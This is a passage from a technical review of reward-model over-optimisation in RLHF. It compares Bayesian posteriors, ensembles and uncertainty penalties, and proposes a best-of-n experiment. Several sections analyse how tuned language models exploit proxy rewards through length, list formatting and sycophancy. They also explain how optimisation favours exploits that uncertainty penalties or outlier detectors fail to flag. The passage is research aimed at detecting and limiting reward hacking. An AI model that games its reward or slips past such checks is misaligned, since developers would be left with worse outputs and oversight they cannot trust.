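In 2024, Yang and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to a reward model and optimised against its score, penalised for uncertainty. The experiment was small even for the time, with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and a proxy reward model of 70 million. Only the low-rank adapter weights had a posterior. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the response pairs used to train the proxy.

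For the test, they sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They did not need new samples for each n. If one sorts the N stored responses to a prompt by proxy score, the response in position i is the best of a random group of n with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold rewards with these weights gives an unbiased estimate for every n up to 12,500, where the KL formula gives about 8.4. The estimate is noisiest at the largest n, because there is then only one possible group per prompt, and that is also where over-optimisation is worst.

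Without a penalty, the gold reward rose and then fell at high KL while the proxy reward kept rising. With a penalty, the gold reward held up considerably better. The deduction grew with n, so selection was in fact moving towards responses that the Laplace approximation marked as uncertain. This supports the premise that exploits tend to lie where the comparisons leave the reward uncertain, at least for a very small proxy. (The paper's conclusion also mentions a gain in reinforcement learning, but its results cover only best-of-n.)

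Yang and colleagues tried k from 1 to 10, and then up to 30. Between 1 and 10, the two penalties did about equally well, with perhaps a slight edge for the variance penalty at low KL. At the largest values of k, the standard-deviation penalty lost more gold reward. They call the variance penalty more robust, but if most of the standard deviations were below 1, it was also weaker at the same k. With a large enough k, either penalty leads to choosing the response with the least uncertainty, whatever its quality.

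The experiment shows that a Gaussian posterior can be good enough to help, but not how much a better posterior would add, since the only comparison was with ensembles. Yang and colleagues also didn't try a penalty that needs no posterior, such as one based on distance from the training responses, so the gain may not depend on the Laplace approximation being accurate. They list a weight decay of zero for the proxy's training, so strictly their Gaussian is centred on the best fit to the data rather than on the peak of the posterior whose curvature it uses.

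### Ensembles, alone and combined

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Coste and colleagues had already tested ensembles in the same kind of synthetic set-up. They combined the members' scores by averaging, by taking the worst case, and by penalising disagreement. Yang and colleagues describe these methods as effective at reducing over-optimisation. Their own ensembles, which only averaged the members' scores, also kept much more gold reward than a single proxy.

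That last result matters for interpreting the rest, because an average contains no deduction for uncertainty. Averaging removes some of each member's individual errors, so a response that exploits one member no longer scores so highly. An ensemble with a penalty may owe part of its success to the averaging. (Averaging cannot remove errors that all the members share.)

Adding a Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved the gold reward further. The formula they used treats the n members' rewards as independent Gaussians with variances Λ₁, …, Λₙ, and deducts k times

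(1/n) · √(Λ₁ + … + Λₙ)

This formula gives the uncertainty of the average if the members' errors are independent. It leaves out the disagreement between the members' predictions, which is what people usually mean by an ensemble's uncertainty. If five members each have a variance of 1, and their predictions also differ from one another with a variance of 1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.45. Treating each member as one plausible region of the posterior gives a total variance of 1 + 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. A larger k could make up for the overall factor of three, but not for leaving out disagreement that varies between responses. The combined method may therefore work better than the experiment showed.

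Yang and colleagues also summarise a comparison of more efficient ensembles by Zhang and colleagues (2024). In best-of-n, ensembles of low-rank adapters did about as well as ensembles of whole models, but ensembles of last layers gave only limited improvements. One likely reason is that last-layer heads trained on the same data tend to converge to the same optimum. Another possible reason is that the most useful disagreement between ensemble members is about the features, in which case a better posterior over the last layer would also be of limited use.

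### RewardUQ: many methods, no optimisation

In February 2026, *RewardUQ* compared four ways of attaching uncertainty to a reward model:

- 20 small neural heads on a frozen language model, each with two layers of 128 units.
- 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own linear head.
- 20 random dropout masks on a model trained by direct preference optimisation, in which the reward is implied by how much more probable the tuned model makes a response than the original model did.
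- A Bayesian linear head on a frozen language model, with a Laplace approximation.

The researchers trained these on three sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. The underlying models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Some were general Qwen 3 models, and others were Skywork reward models that other developers had already tuned on about 26 million comparisons.

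Each method gives every response an interval, r ± βu, where u is the reported standard deviation. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. If T pairs are ranked correctly and F wrongly, and CT and CF of these are confident, the main ranking score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

For example, a model might rank 80 of 100 pairs correctly and be confident about 40 of those 80 and 5 of its 20 errors. Its score would be 40/84 − 5/36 = 0.34.

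The Bayesian linear head had the best score in most settings, but fell behind the ensemble of small heads when both were trained on the 62,000 pairs. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods with a frozen language model did much better on Skywork features than on general Qwen features. On the Qwen features, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features during training. Larger models also did better, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

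Features are part of the model, so most of the variation in these results came from changing the model error. A flow on the same last layer would leave that error unchanged. The head that came first in most settings has a covariance that omits the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and is therefore too narrow, which is further evidence that the score measures little of the approximation error. This head also used β = 0.5, while the small heads and dropout used β = 2, so the reported standard deviations were not on a common scale.

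The intervals have a similar problem to the raw variance of a linear head. Suppose two responses each have a reward standard deviation of 1, and their rewards have a correlation of 0.9 because the responses share most of their features. The gap between their rewards then has a standard deviation of only 0.45. With β = 2, however, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the mean rewards exceeds 4, about nine times that standard deviation. The intervals could therefore overlap even when the posterior is nearly certain which response has the higher reward.

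*RewardUQ* also checks whether the intervals, converted into bounds on the probability of each choice, contain the observed frequencies. Errors on this measure were mostly below 0.01 for two representative models. But only a bound that excludes the observed frequency adds to the error, so very wide intervals add none.

The benchmark includes no flows and no optimisation against the scores. The researchers left out optimisation so they could assess the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. This makes the comparison clean, but every response in RewardBench was written independently of the reward model under test. A method could therefore rank first on the benchmark and still assign no uncertainty to responses produced by optimisation.

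### A Weibull posterior that was optimised against

Three reward models from 2026 use distributions other than the Gaussian, and are the nearest thing to a test of flexible posteriors. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, introduced the only one of the three with a posterior over weights. It computes the reward as

r(x, y) = θ·Φ

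where θ is a vector of 1,024 factors computed for each response and Φ holds one weight per factor for all responses. Neither can be negative, and priors favour values near zero. The hope is that the model learns separate, recognisable factors and gives no weight to those that reflect mere length or style.

Both θ and Φ have independent Weibull distributions, which cover positive numbers and can be strongly skewed. Training samples them by passing uniform noise v through an invertible function:

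draw = λ · (−log(1 − v))^(1/κ), with learned scale λ and shape κ

The posterior over Φ is therefore technically a tiny flow, in which no coordinate depends on another.

Duan and colleagues ran a best-of-n test with two language models of about 2 billion parameters, 1,000 prompts and n up to 405, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. As n grew, selecting responses with the ordinary Bradley-Terry proxy led to over-optimisation, while the gold reward of responses chosen by the Weibull model kept rising. This is an improvement under optimisation, but the pressure was lower than in Yang and colleagues' test, with a KL of at most 5, so the gold reward may still peak at a higher KL.

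The test also used no uncertainty penalty. Duan and colleagues selected on the model's score, so the width of the posterior had no direct effect on the choice, and the gain must have come from a better score.

Their ablation supports the same conclusion. The training loss gives the KL terms, which keep the posterior near the prior, a weight of 10⁻⁵. When they lowered this weight to 10⁻⁶, RewardBench accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.5% in their main results and 64.5% for the Bradley-Terry model. So most of the gain over Bradley-Terry does not depend on how strongly the prior constrains the posterior. They did not test the same non-negative factors with point estimates instead of distributions, which would show how much of the gain comes from the factor structure and how much from the posterior.

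For Φ, a factor of 10⁻⁵ is close to what the ELBO requires, which is 1/40,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, because the loss is averaged over 40,000 comparisons. But θ is sampled separately for each response, so its correct factor is about 1. As printed, the loss therefore makes the prior on θ about 100,000 times too weak. Because log σ is concave, noise in the reward lowers its average. Training will tend to reduce the noise in θ, and the weak prior does little to prevent this, so the resulting spread is not a sound measure of uncertainty.

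In the experiments with low-rank adapters, the Weibull model trained with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, while the baselines used 10⁻⁵. The higher rate could also explain some of its faster learning, and perhaps some of its higher accuracy after the same two passes through the data.

The best evidence for the added structure is that it reduced length bias. On test pairs where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for the Bradley-Terry model and 0.12 for the Weibull model. Length bias is a likely route to over-optimisation. The Weibull model reduced the bias in the learned reward itself, whereas an uncertainty penalty would only have reduced the gain from exploiting it.

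The reinforcement-learning results are weaker than the reported averages suggest. Duan and colleagues tuned two language models against their reward model and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but the averages printed for the untuned models don't match the listed scores. Using those scores, the first model's average rose from 67.5 to 75.0, mostly because of two question-answering tests, and the second's rose from 62.1 to 62.3. Four of the five other reward models they tried did better on the second model. In a blind comparison, human experts preferred the tuned version of the first model to the untuned one in 51% of cases, with 18% ties. This shows that the tuning helped, but not that it helped more than tuning with an ordinary reward model would have.

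### A Beta posterior with a preset confidence

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model that reads a few example comparisons before scoring and adapts to the preferences they show. Its uncertainty is about one number, the probability z that a rater with those preferences would choose a given response over another. The posterior for z is a Beta distribution,

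z ~ Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ)

with mean μ, given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and confidence τ. A larger τ makes the distribution narrower. The loss combines the fit to the observed choice with a KL term that pulls the posterior towards a uniform prior. The KL term has weight λ/N, where N is the number of example comparisons.

They prove that the loss for a single comparison has one best solution, at

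τ = 2 + N/λ and μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ = 0.1 and N = 8, this gives τ = 82 and μ = 0.988. Starting from a uniform prior, it would take 80 raters all making the same choice to reach this posterior. The data contain only one choice, which gives an exact posterior with a mean of two thirds.

The confidence in this solution depends only on λ and N, even when raters disagree. If a share p of them prefer one response, the best solution is Beta(1 + 80p, 1 + 80(1 − p)), whose two parameters still add up to 82. The objective does not push τ lower for kinds of response that are rare in the training data. A trained network's τ will vary, since no network reaches the optimum everywhere, but it is not guaranteed to be lower for responses that exploit the reward model.

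Hong and colleagues present the theorem as protection against over-optimisation, because μ stays below 1 and the score gap cannot grow without limit. In the example, the best gap is log 81, or about 4.4. This bound limits the fit to training pairs, but over-optimisation depends on the scores of responses far from those pairs. Hong and colleagues report no curve of gold reward against KL.

They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using only the reward model to score its answers. With λ = 0.1, it then solved 53.8% of 500 test problems, compared with 51.4% after training with a Bradley-Terry model and 50.4% after training with an exact check of the answers. With λ = 0.5, it solved 50.2%. Sampling error alone is about 2.2 points for each percentage, so the differences are not conclusive.

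In this experiment, each response's score was multiplied by its own contribution to the confidence. When the score is negative, lower confidence raises the product towards zero, so this is not an uncertainty penalty. The ranking also depends on where zero lies on the score scale, which comparisons cannot determine. Suppose one response has a score of 1 and a confidence of 2, and another has a score of 1.5 and a confidence of 1. The products are 2 and 1.5, so the first response wins. Subtracting 2 from both scores changes no predicted preference, but the products become −2 and −0.5, so the second response wins.

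Their ablation is the most informative of the three about the shape of the distribution. They measured how closely the model's choices followed the mix of preferences in 32 examples. The average error was 0.26 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, 0.25 with the Beta distribution but no KL term, 0.14 with a fixed KL term and 0.10 with a weighted one. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the regularisation, not the Beta distribution. But the test measures steerability, so it doesn't show whether regularisation matters as much for over-optimisation.

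### Dirichlet weights and Gaussian features

The last of the three models, *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), imitates a rater who first decides which criteria matter for a prompt and then judges the response. The criteria's weights follow a Dirichlet distribution, which covers sets of positive numbers that add up to one, and the response's features follow a Gaussian. A decoder turns both into a reward, so each draw represents one interpretation of a given prompt and response. The network's own weights are point estimates, so the spread of rewards across draws is not a posterior over reward models.

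Liu and colleagues used this reward model to tune two language models and had GPT-4o judge the results. Compared with an ordinary reward model, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 55.3% to 65.5% for one language model and from 60.4% to 84.0% for the other. On AlpacaEval, the second model's raw win rate rose from 44.8% to 48.1%, but its length-corrected win rate fell from 55.3% to 52.0%. These results are consistent with part of the gain coming from longer answers, and length is a familiar target of over-optimisation.

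These are single measurements at the end of training, with no record of how far each model had moved from its starting point. A better final score could come from a better reward model or from stopping nearer the peak. In their ablation, Liu and colleagues removed only the term that ties the weights to ratings for honesty, helpfulness and similar qualities, and accuracy hardly changed. They did not replace the two distributions with point estimates.

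They also prove a bound on how often the model will misrank new pairs. The bound's complexity penalty adds up KL terms over all the training pairs, so it doesn't vanish as the data grow. If those terms average 2 per pair, the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

None of the three papers attributes an improvement under optimisation to the shape of a posterior. The best-supported explanation for the improvement is sparse factors in the Weibull model and regularisation in the Beta model.

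### The missing experiment

Apart from the tiny independent flow in the Weibull model, no published work appears to have put a flow posterior on a language reward model and then optimised against it. Such an experiment would not need much compute, because all the posteriors can share one set of responses.

1. Take a language model already tuned for reward modelling, freeze it, and store its final features for every response.
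2. Treat a larger reward model as the truth, and draw each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities that its scores imply.
3. Fit several posteriors to the same comparisons with the same prior: a Laplace approximation, a full-covariance Gaussian fitted by the ELBO, a flow, an ensemble of heads, and a long Monte Carlo run.
4. Sample 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, as Yang and colleagues did, and score all of them under draws from each posterior.
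5. For each n, select the response with the highest penalised score, and record its gold reward, its reported uncertainty and its actual error.

With 4,096 features per response, the stored features take up about 100 gigabytes. Scoring all 12.5 million responses under 1,000 draws takes about 50 trillion multiplications, which is at most a few minutes on a modern graphics card. Generating the responses takes most of the compute, and adding another posterior takes little more. Because the responses are selected from the same pool under every posterior, much of the noise cancels in comparisons between posteriors.

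The random labels in step 2 make the likelihood correct and put the proxy's rewards on the same scale as the gold rewards. If the response with the higher gold reward always won, the fitted weights would grow until the prior limited them, and the proxy's errors would have no natural unit. Repeating the experiment with raters who favour long answers could then show what happens when the likelihood is wrong.

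Best-of-n makes it easy to compare methods at equal optimisation because, if repeats and ties are rare, the KL divergence at a given n is the same for every scoring rule. Penalty strength is harder to match, because the same k deducts more when the posterior is wider. The results should therefore include each method at a shared k and at its own best k, chosen on separate prompts. The penalty should use the uncertainty in the difference between a response's reward and the average reward for the same prompt, so that constants shared by all responses cancel.

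The fitted Gaussian is included because a flow could beat the Laplace approximation just by having a better centre or width. Comparing the flow with a Gaussian that has exactly the same mean and covariance would isolate the effect of the flow's shape. A standard-deviation or variance penalty necessarily selects the same responses with either distribution, so this comparison needs a 5% bound or a worst-case score.

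Plotting gold reward and reported uncertainty against KL would then separate approximation error from error in the model. If gold reward stays higher with the Monte Carlo posterior than with the Laplace approximation, and the flow matches the Monte Carlo result, the flow has reduced over-optimisation by removing approximation error. If gold reward also falls with the Monte Carlo posterior while reported uncertainty stays low, the error comes from the model. Gold reward might even fall further with the Monte Carlo posterior than with the Laplace approximation, as it would in the example of ten one-sided comparisons if the policy exploited length.

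The number of comparisons should also vary, from perhaps 2,000 to 60,000. An experiment that used only 60,000 comparisons could find no difference between the posteriors simply because they had all become nearly Gaussian.

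## Errors that even an exact posterior does not report

An uncertainty penalty helps only if the posterior is wide at the responses that exploit the reward model. The best-of-n tests with Laplace penalties suggest it often is, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this. If the prior, the likelihood or the features are wrong, even the exact posterior can be narrow around a wrong reward.

### A bias that all raters share

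Suppose each unit of confident tone makes a response 0.5 points worse, but raters overrate each unit by 1 point. They then choose as if it were worth +0.5 points. The table shows a typical posterior for the weight on tone, under a wide prior, after N comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of tone.

| N | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviations from mean to true value | Mean minus one standard deviation |
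|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 5 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 15 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.021 | 48 | 0.48 |

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the bias from raters' states as systematic rather than random label noise. A reward model that fits the raters' choices exactly turns the whole resulting shift in their log-odds into reward. Collecting more comparisons then shrinks the uncertainty penalty on a feature that raters favour because of this bias, even though the feature makes responses worse.

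Recording who made each choice reveals only some of the raters' biases. *BA-DPO* (2026) splits each rater's bias into the average across raters and that rater's deviation from it. The average depends only on the prompt and the response, so the learned reward can include it. The deviations also depend on the rater, so no single reward function can represent them. A developer can therefore find biases that differ between raters, but not a bias that all raters share equally.

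One could also add the bias to the model. If w is the true weight on tone and b the shared bias, the comparisons determine only the sum w + b. With standard Gaussian priors on both, and unlimited data showing that the sum is 0.5, the posterior for w has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The true value of −0.5 is about one standard deviation from the mean, so the posterior does reflect the uncertainty. But its width comes from the prior on b. If the developer had given b a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the true value would be ten standard deviations from the mean. *JABER* (2026) proves a similar result for checking annotations. If "the label is right" and "the label is wrong but the check is biased" predict the same evidence, repeating the check never moves the ratio of their probabilities from its prior value.

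The likelihood can also be wrong when no set of scores reproduces the raters' choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses, a, b, c and d. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores can't represent this cycle, so with unlimited data the posterior concentrates on a compromise set of scores. The compromise gives c and d a slightly higher average reward than a and b, even though the average log-odds between the two groups favour a and b.

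### Different responses with the same features

Suppose a frozen network encodes whether a response cites a source, but not whether the source exists. Two responses that differ only in whether the cited source is real then have the same features z. The two responses therefore get the same reward θ·z under every θ, and so under every draw from any posterior over θ.

A small difference in features doesn't help much. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation τ on each weight, Bradley-Terry comparisons can only reduce the variance in any direction, so the standard deviation of the gap between two responses is at most

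τ · |z − z′|

If τ is 5 and the feature vectors are 0.02 apart, this limit is 0.1, even if people would rate the responses 5 points apart.

A posterior over the whole network could be wide here, because the two responses differ in their text. But if the raters never checked citations either, they treated real and invented ones alike, and this shared bias makes even that posterior narrow.

### Directions the data never covered

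For features that did not vary in any comparison, the exact posterior is the same as the prior, so its width is right only if the developer chose a suitable prior width. Suppose people dislike one of these features by 3 points per unit. With a prior standard deviation of 5, the true weight is a plausible 0.6 standard deviations from zero. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, it is 6 standard deviations from zero, and an uncertainty penalty will deduct far too little. Choosing the prior width by marginal likelihood doesn't solve this, because the comparisons contain no information about the feature, and a width shared across features reflects only those that did vary.

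Izmailov and colleagues found that such directions are much more common than pixels that are always black, because one exists whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is the same for every training example. Adding noise to test images breaks these regularities, so weights drawn from the prior start to affect the predictions.

The paper's analysis of variational inference matters for flows. A Gaussian with a full covariance can match the prior in a direction the training data don't cover and keep that direction independent of the others. The full-covariance Gaussian with the highest ELBO does this, so it has the same problem as the exact posterior. A mean-field Gaussian usually can't do this, because the direction mixes several weights. The paper's experiments compared ordinary training, a mean-field Gaussian and HMC on handwritten digits.

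| Test images | Ordinary training | Mean-field Gaussian | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |

The method closest to the exact posterior had the lowest accuracy on both kinds of altered image. Izmailov and colleagues tested only the mean-field Gaussian, so the result for a full covariance is theoretical. An inverse autoregressive flow over the same weights includes full-covariance Gaussians as special cases, so a well-fitted flow should have the same problem.

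Heavier-tailed priors did not help. On digits with changed brightness or added fog, a convolutional network with a Laplace prior was no more accurate than chance, while an ensemble of ten networks trained in the ordinary way stayed above 90% accuracy. Weight decay protects the ensemble's members here, but it also makes their predictions similar on inputs unlike anything in the training data, so disagreement among them is a poor warning there.

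### Selection against the penalty

A penalised score equals

gold reward + (error − k·s)

where the error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, and s is the reported standard deviation. An error therefore raises a response's score only by the amount that exceeds the penalty. The optimiser gains most from responses with a large error and a small s.

For a small example, suppose a language model produces four types of response, and every response of a type has the same scores.

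| Type | Share of responses | Gold reward | Proxy reward | Reported standard deviation | Penalised score (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Good | 9% | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Flagged exploit | 1% | −2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Unflagged exploit | 0.1% | −2 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring type among the n samples. With the penalty, that is an unflagged exploit whenever the samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last three columns of the next table describe the response chosen with the penalty. The final column gives the chance that its gold reward lies within two reported standard deviations of its proxy reward.

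| n | Gold reward, no penalty | Gold reward, penalty | Flagged exploit chosen | Unflagged exploit chosen | Gold reward within two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | −0.68 | 1.62 | under 0.01% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | −2.00 | −0.53 | 0% | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | −2.00 | −2.00 | 0% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

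Unflagged exploits make up 9% of all exploits in the unoptimised responses, 20% of those chosen at n = 10, and nearly all of those chosen at n = 100. The average reported standard deviation falls slightly, from 0.54 to 0.50, while the average error grows from 0.08 to 6. A larger k would not help, because good responses and unflagged exploits have the same reported standard deviation.

On ordinary responses, this posterior's two-standard-deviation intervals contain the gold reward 99.9% of the time, so they look too wide, if anything. The posterior would pass a standard calibration test. When choosing settings, *RewardUQ* rejects any whose calibration error exceeds 0.05 on about 1,000 validation comparisons. In this example, a set of that size would contain only about two unflagged exploits.

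Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty selects in a similar way. At its optimum, it multiplies the probability of each response by exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. In the example, the tuned model then produces e^(2/λ)/90 unflagged exploits per good response. This is one exploit per 12 good responses at λ = 1, but 33 exploits per good response at λ = 0.25. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula, in which the gold reward lost by optimising a proxy depends on exp(error/λ). The influence of an error therefore grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

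Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that when a language model is tuned on the average of m reward models drawn independently from some distribution, its gold reward approaches what tuning on the distribution's mean reward would give, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√m. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, and they ran no experiments on ensembles. With enough models, averaging removes over-optimisation if the mean is the gold reward, but if the models share a bias, the language model ends up optimised for the biased reward. The distribution could also be a posterior. Replacing a Gaussian approximation with a flow then changes the mean reward that the average approaches, but at best to the mean of the exact posterior.

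A reward that predicts well in training can still do harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature. In its small example, tuning lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

### Ensembles whose members share errors

The best-known evidence that reward models share errors comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?* They trained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, with five models at each size that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and summarising news articles accurately. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

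On test data similar to the training data, the 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more under optimisation. On the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, but also overrated each other's top choices. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty. A last-layer posterior does too, because it keeps the features fixed.

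Eisenstein and colleagues next combined five reward models at a time. They chose Reddit summaries by best-of-n and evaluated them with a larger reward model. With 3-billion-parameter models, summaries chosen using a single model beat those of the unoptimised language model 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average, or using the lowest of the five scores, usually did no better than a plain average.

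During reinforcement learning, however, the outputs changed in ways that nobody wanted:

- In dialogue, the share of responses formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the training data to roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the post.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

These changes occurred both with single reward models and with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

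This result doesn't settle what an exact posterior would do. The ensembles whose outputs they tracked used a plain average, with no penalty for disagreement. Five trained networks are also a crude approximation to a posterior, and their agreement could be due to approximation error. The answer may differ between the exploits. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so an exact posterior would probably reward length too, as in the example of ten one-sided comparisons. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the comparisons gave little direct reason to reward them, and an exact posterior might have been uncertain about them.

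### When staying close to the data did not help

Another precaution is to keep the language model close to familiar behaviour before optimising it against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) reported in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this made later over-optimisation worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed preference data at three levels of conservatism, where a higher level keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then tuned each version on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and measured the true reward as the share of correct answers.

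The measure of over-optimisation was how far the proxy reward outgrew the true reward, summed over the run. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. Yet the most conservative version's responses were the closest to the reward models' training data, with an average distance of 0.163, against 0.175 for the least conservative. A detector based only on this distance would have ranked the three versions in the wrong order.

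The evidence is weak, though. Three values fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The measure divides each reward by its starting value plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the least conservative version, the gap between proxy and true reward fell as low as −3 million, as expected if the starting accuracy was zero and the later accuracy was about a third. The total leaves out all negative gaps. Sahoo and colleagues say the effect arises because conservative training makes the model's outputs less varied, but the measured variety was almost identical in all three versions, and their proof implies that variety should increase with conservatism.

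The study also did not test an uncertainty penalty in the training reward. Disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09 as the measured over-optimisation increased. If the main result is right, penalising this disagreement might have reduced the over-optimisation.

### What a penalty can still do

Penalties still help against the errors that the posterior does report. In the invented example, the penalty raises the gold reward at n = 100 from −0.68 to 1.62, and it also makes the best n much larger. Many developers could stop optimising at that point. Unflagged exploits dominate only when the optimisation is strong enough to find them, so how rare they are matters as much as whether they exist.

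A better posterior can also flag some exploits that a worse one misses. For example, if an approximation is too narrow because of mode collapse, a flow that recovers the lost mode will increase the penalty where it should. The argument from model error applies only to the exploits that are still unflagged.

It is harder to show that penalising disagreement within an ensemble of reward models improves much on averaging their scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tuned four language models against several kinds of reward model, including ensembles with and without such a penalty, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with those from its own method, InfoRM. On helpfulness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM won 34.8% and lost 22.0% of comparisons with the plain average, but won 44.9% and lost 19.6% against the penalised average. The penalty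 seems to have made the ensemble worse there and on Mistral-7B, and it made almost no difference on two Llama models. This evidence is indirect because each ensemble was compared with InfoRM, and a different penalty strength might have worked better.

### Coverage under optimisation

The most direct check for unreported errors is to measure whether the posterior's intervals still contain the truth as optimisation proceeds:

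1. Save responses from several stages, such as n = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, or successive checkpoints of reinforcement learning.
2. Pair each one with a random response from the unoptimised model to the same prompt.
3. Compute the posterior's interval for the difference in reward, and its predicted probability that the optimised response wins.
4. Obtain gold scores or new human choices for a random sample of the pairs.
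5. Report the results for each stage separately.

If a gold reward model is on the same scale, one can count how often the interval contains the gold difference. A single human choice doesn't reveal the true difference, so with human choices one compares predicted and observed win rates over many pairs.

Detecting the error takes far fewer labels on optimised responses than on random ones. Suppose raters compare each chosen response in the invented example with an ordinary one. At n = 1,000, the average proxy scores imply that the chosen response wins 94% of the time, but the true rate is 40%, so a few dozen comparisons would expose the error. At n = 100, the rates are 89% and 81%, and about 200 comparisons would be enough. At n = 1, the rates differ by only one percentage point, and detecting the difference would take more than 20,000 comparisons.

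A fall in coverage doesn't show what caused it. If a long Monte Carlo run on the same model has the same low coverage, a better approximation won't raise it. Adding the new labels to the training data may help, provided the features can represent what the model got wrong. But the next round of optimisation will search for different errors, so coverage has to be measured again.

Labels from the same raters, or from others with the same habits, will not reveal a bias that all these raters share. A gold model can have a similar weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their tuned models both with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more over-optimisation. Detecting a shared bias requires evidence from a source with different errors, such as experts with time to check every claim, or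 tasks with verifiable answers.

### Detectors without a posterior over weights

Some methods are designed to detect exploits without estimating uncertainty about the weights. InfoRM, the reward model of Miao and colleagues, compresses each response into a short random vector before scoring it. To discard irrelevant features such as length, the training objective favours vectors that predict the raters' choice and penalises other information they retain about the response.

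Miao and colleagues then measure how unusual a compressed response s is. With μ and Σ the mean and covariance of these vectors for responses from the language model before reinforcement learning, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This distance, D, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the original responses varied little. If the original responses' vectors were exactly Gaussian, D² would follow a chi-squared distribution, and about 1% of those responses would exceed its 99th percentile. The share of new responses above that threshold serves as a warning signal. With an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low early in reinforcement learning and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues found that responses GPT-4 had marked as exploits had much larger distances than other responses, across four language models and fifteen datasets.

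Subtracting a multiple of D from the reward also helped in training. On harmlessness prompts with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the results with this penalty in 39.2% of cases and those with InfoRM alone in 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts the difference was small, 28.2% against 24.2%.

The method has several limits:

- GPT-4 looked for known patterns, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so the results say little about new kinds of exploit.
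- The distance is measured from the earlier model's responses. A response that is better in a new way can be an outlier, while an exploit that was already common is not.
- In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploits, so one can't simply add the test to an existing reward model.
- Even with InfoRM, some over-optimisation remained on harmlessness prompts.
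- Miao and colleagues filter the reference responses to make them more nearly Gaussian, so the 1% false-alarm rate is only nominal.

The distance also resembles a last-layer Laplace variance, zᵀH⁻¹z, which is large in directions where the training comparisons varied little. Both depend on the features, so neither can flag an exploit whose features match those of a good response. Compression may make such matches more likely, since it is designed to discard information. Once D is part of the reward, the optimiser will select exploits with a small D, just as it selects those with a small reported standard deviation.

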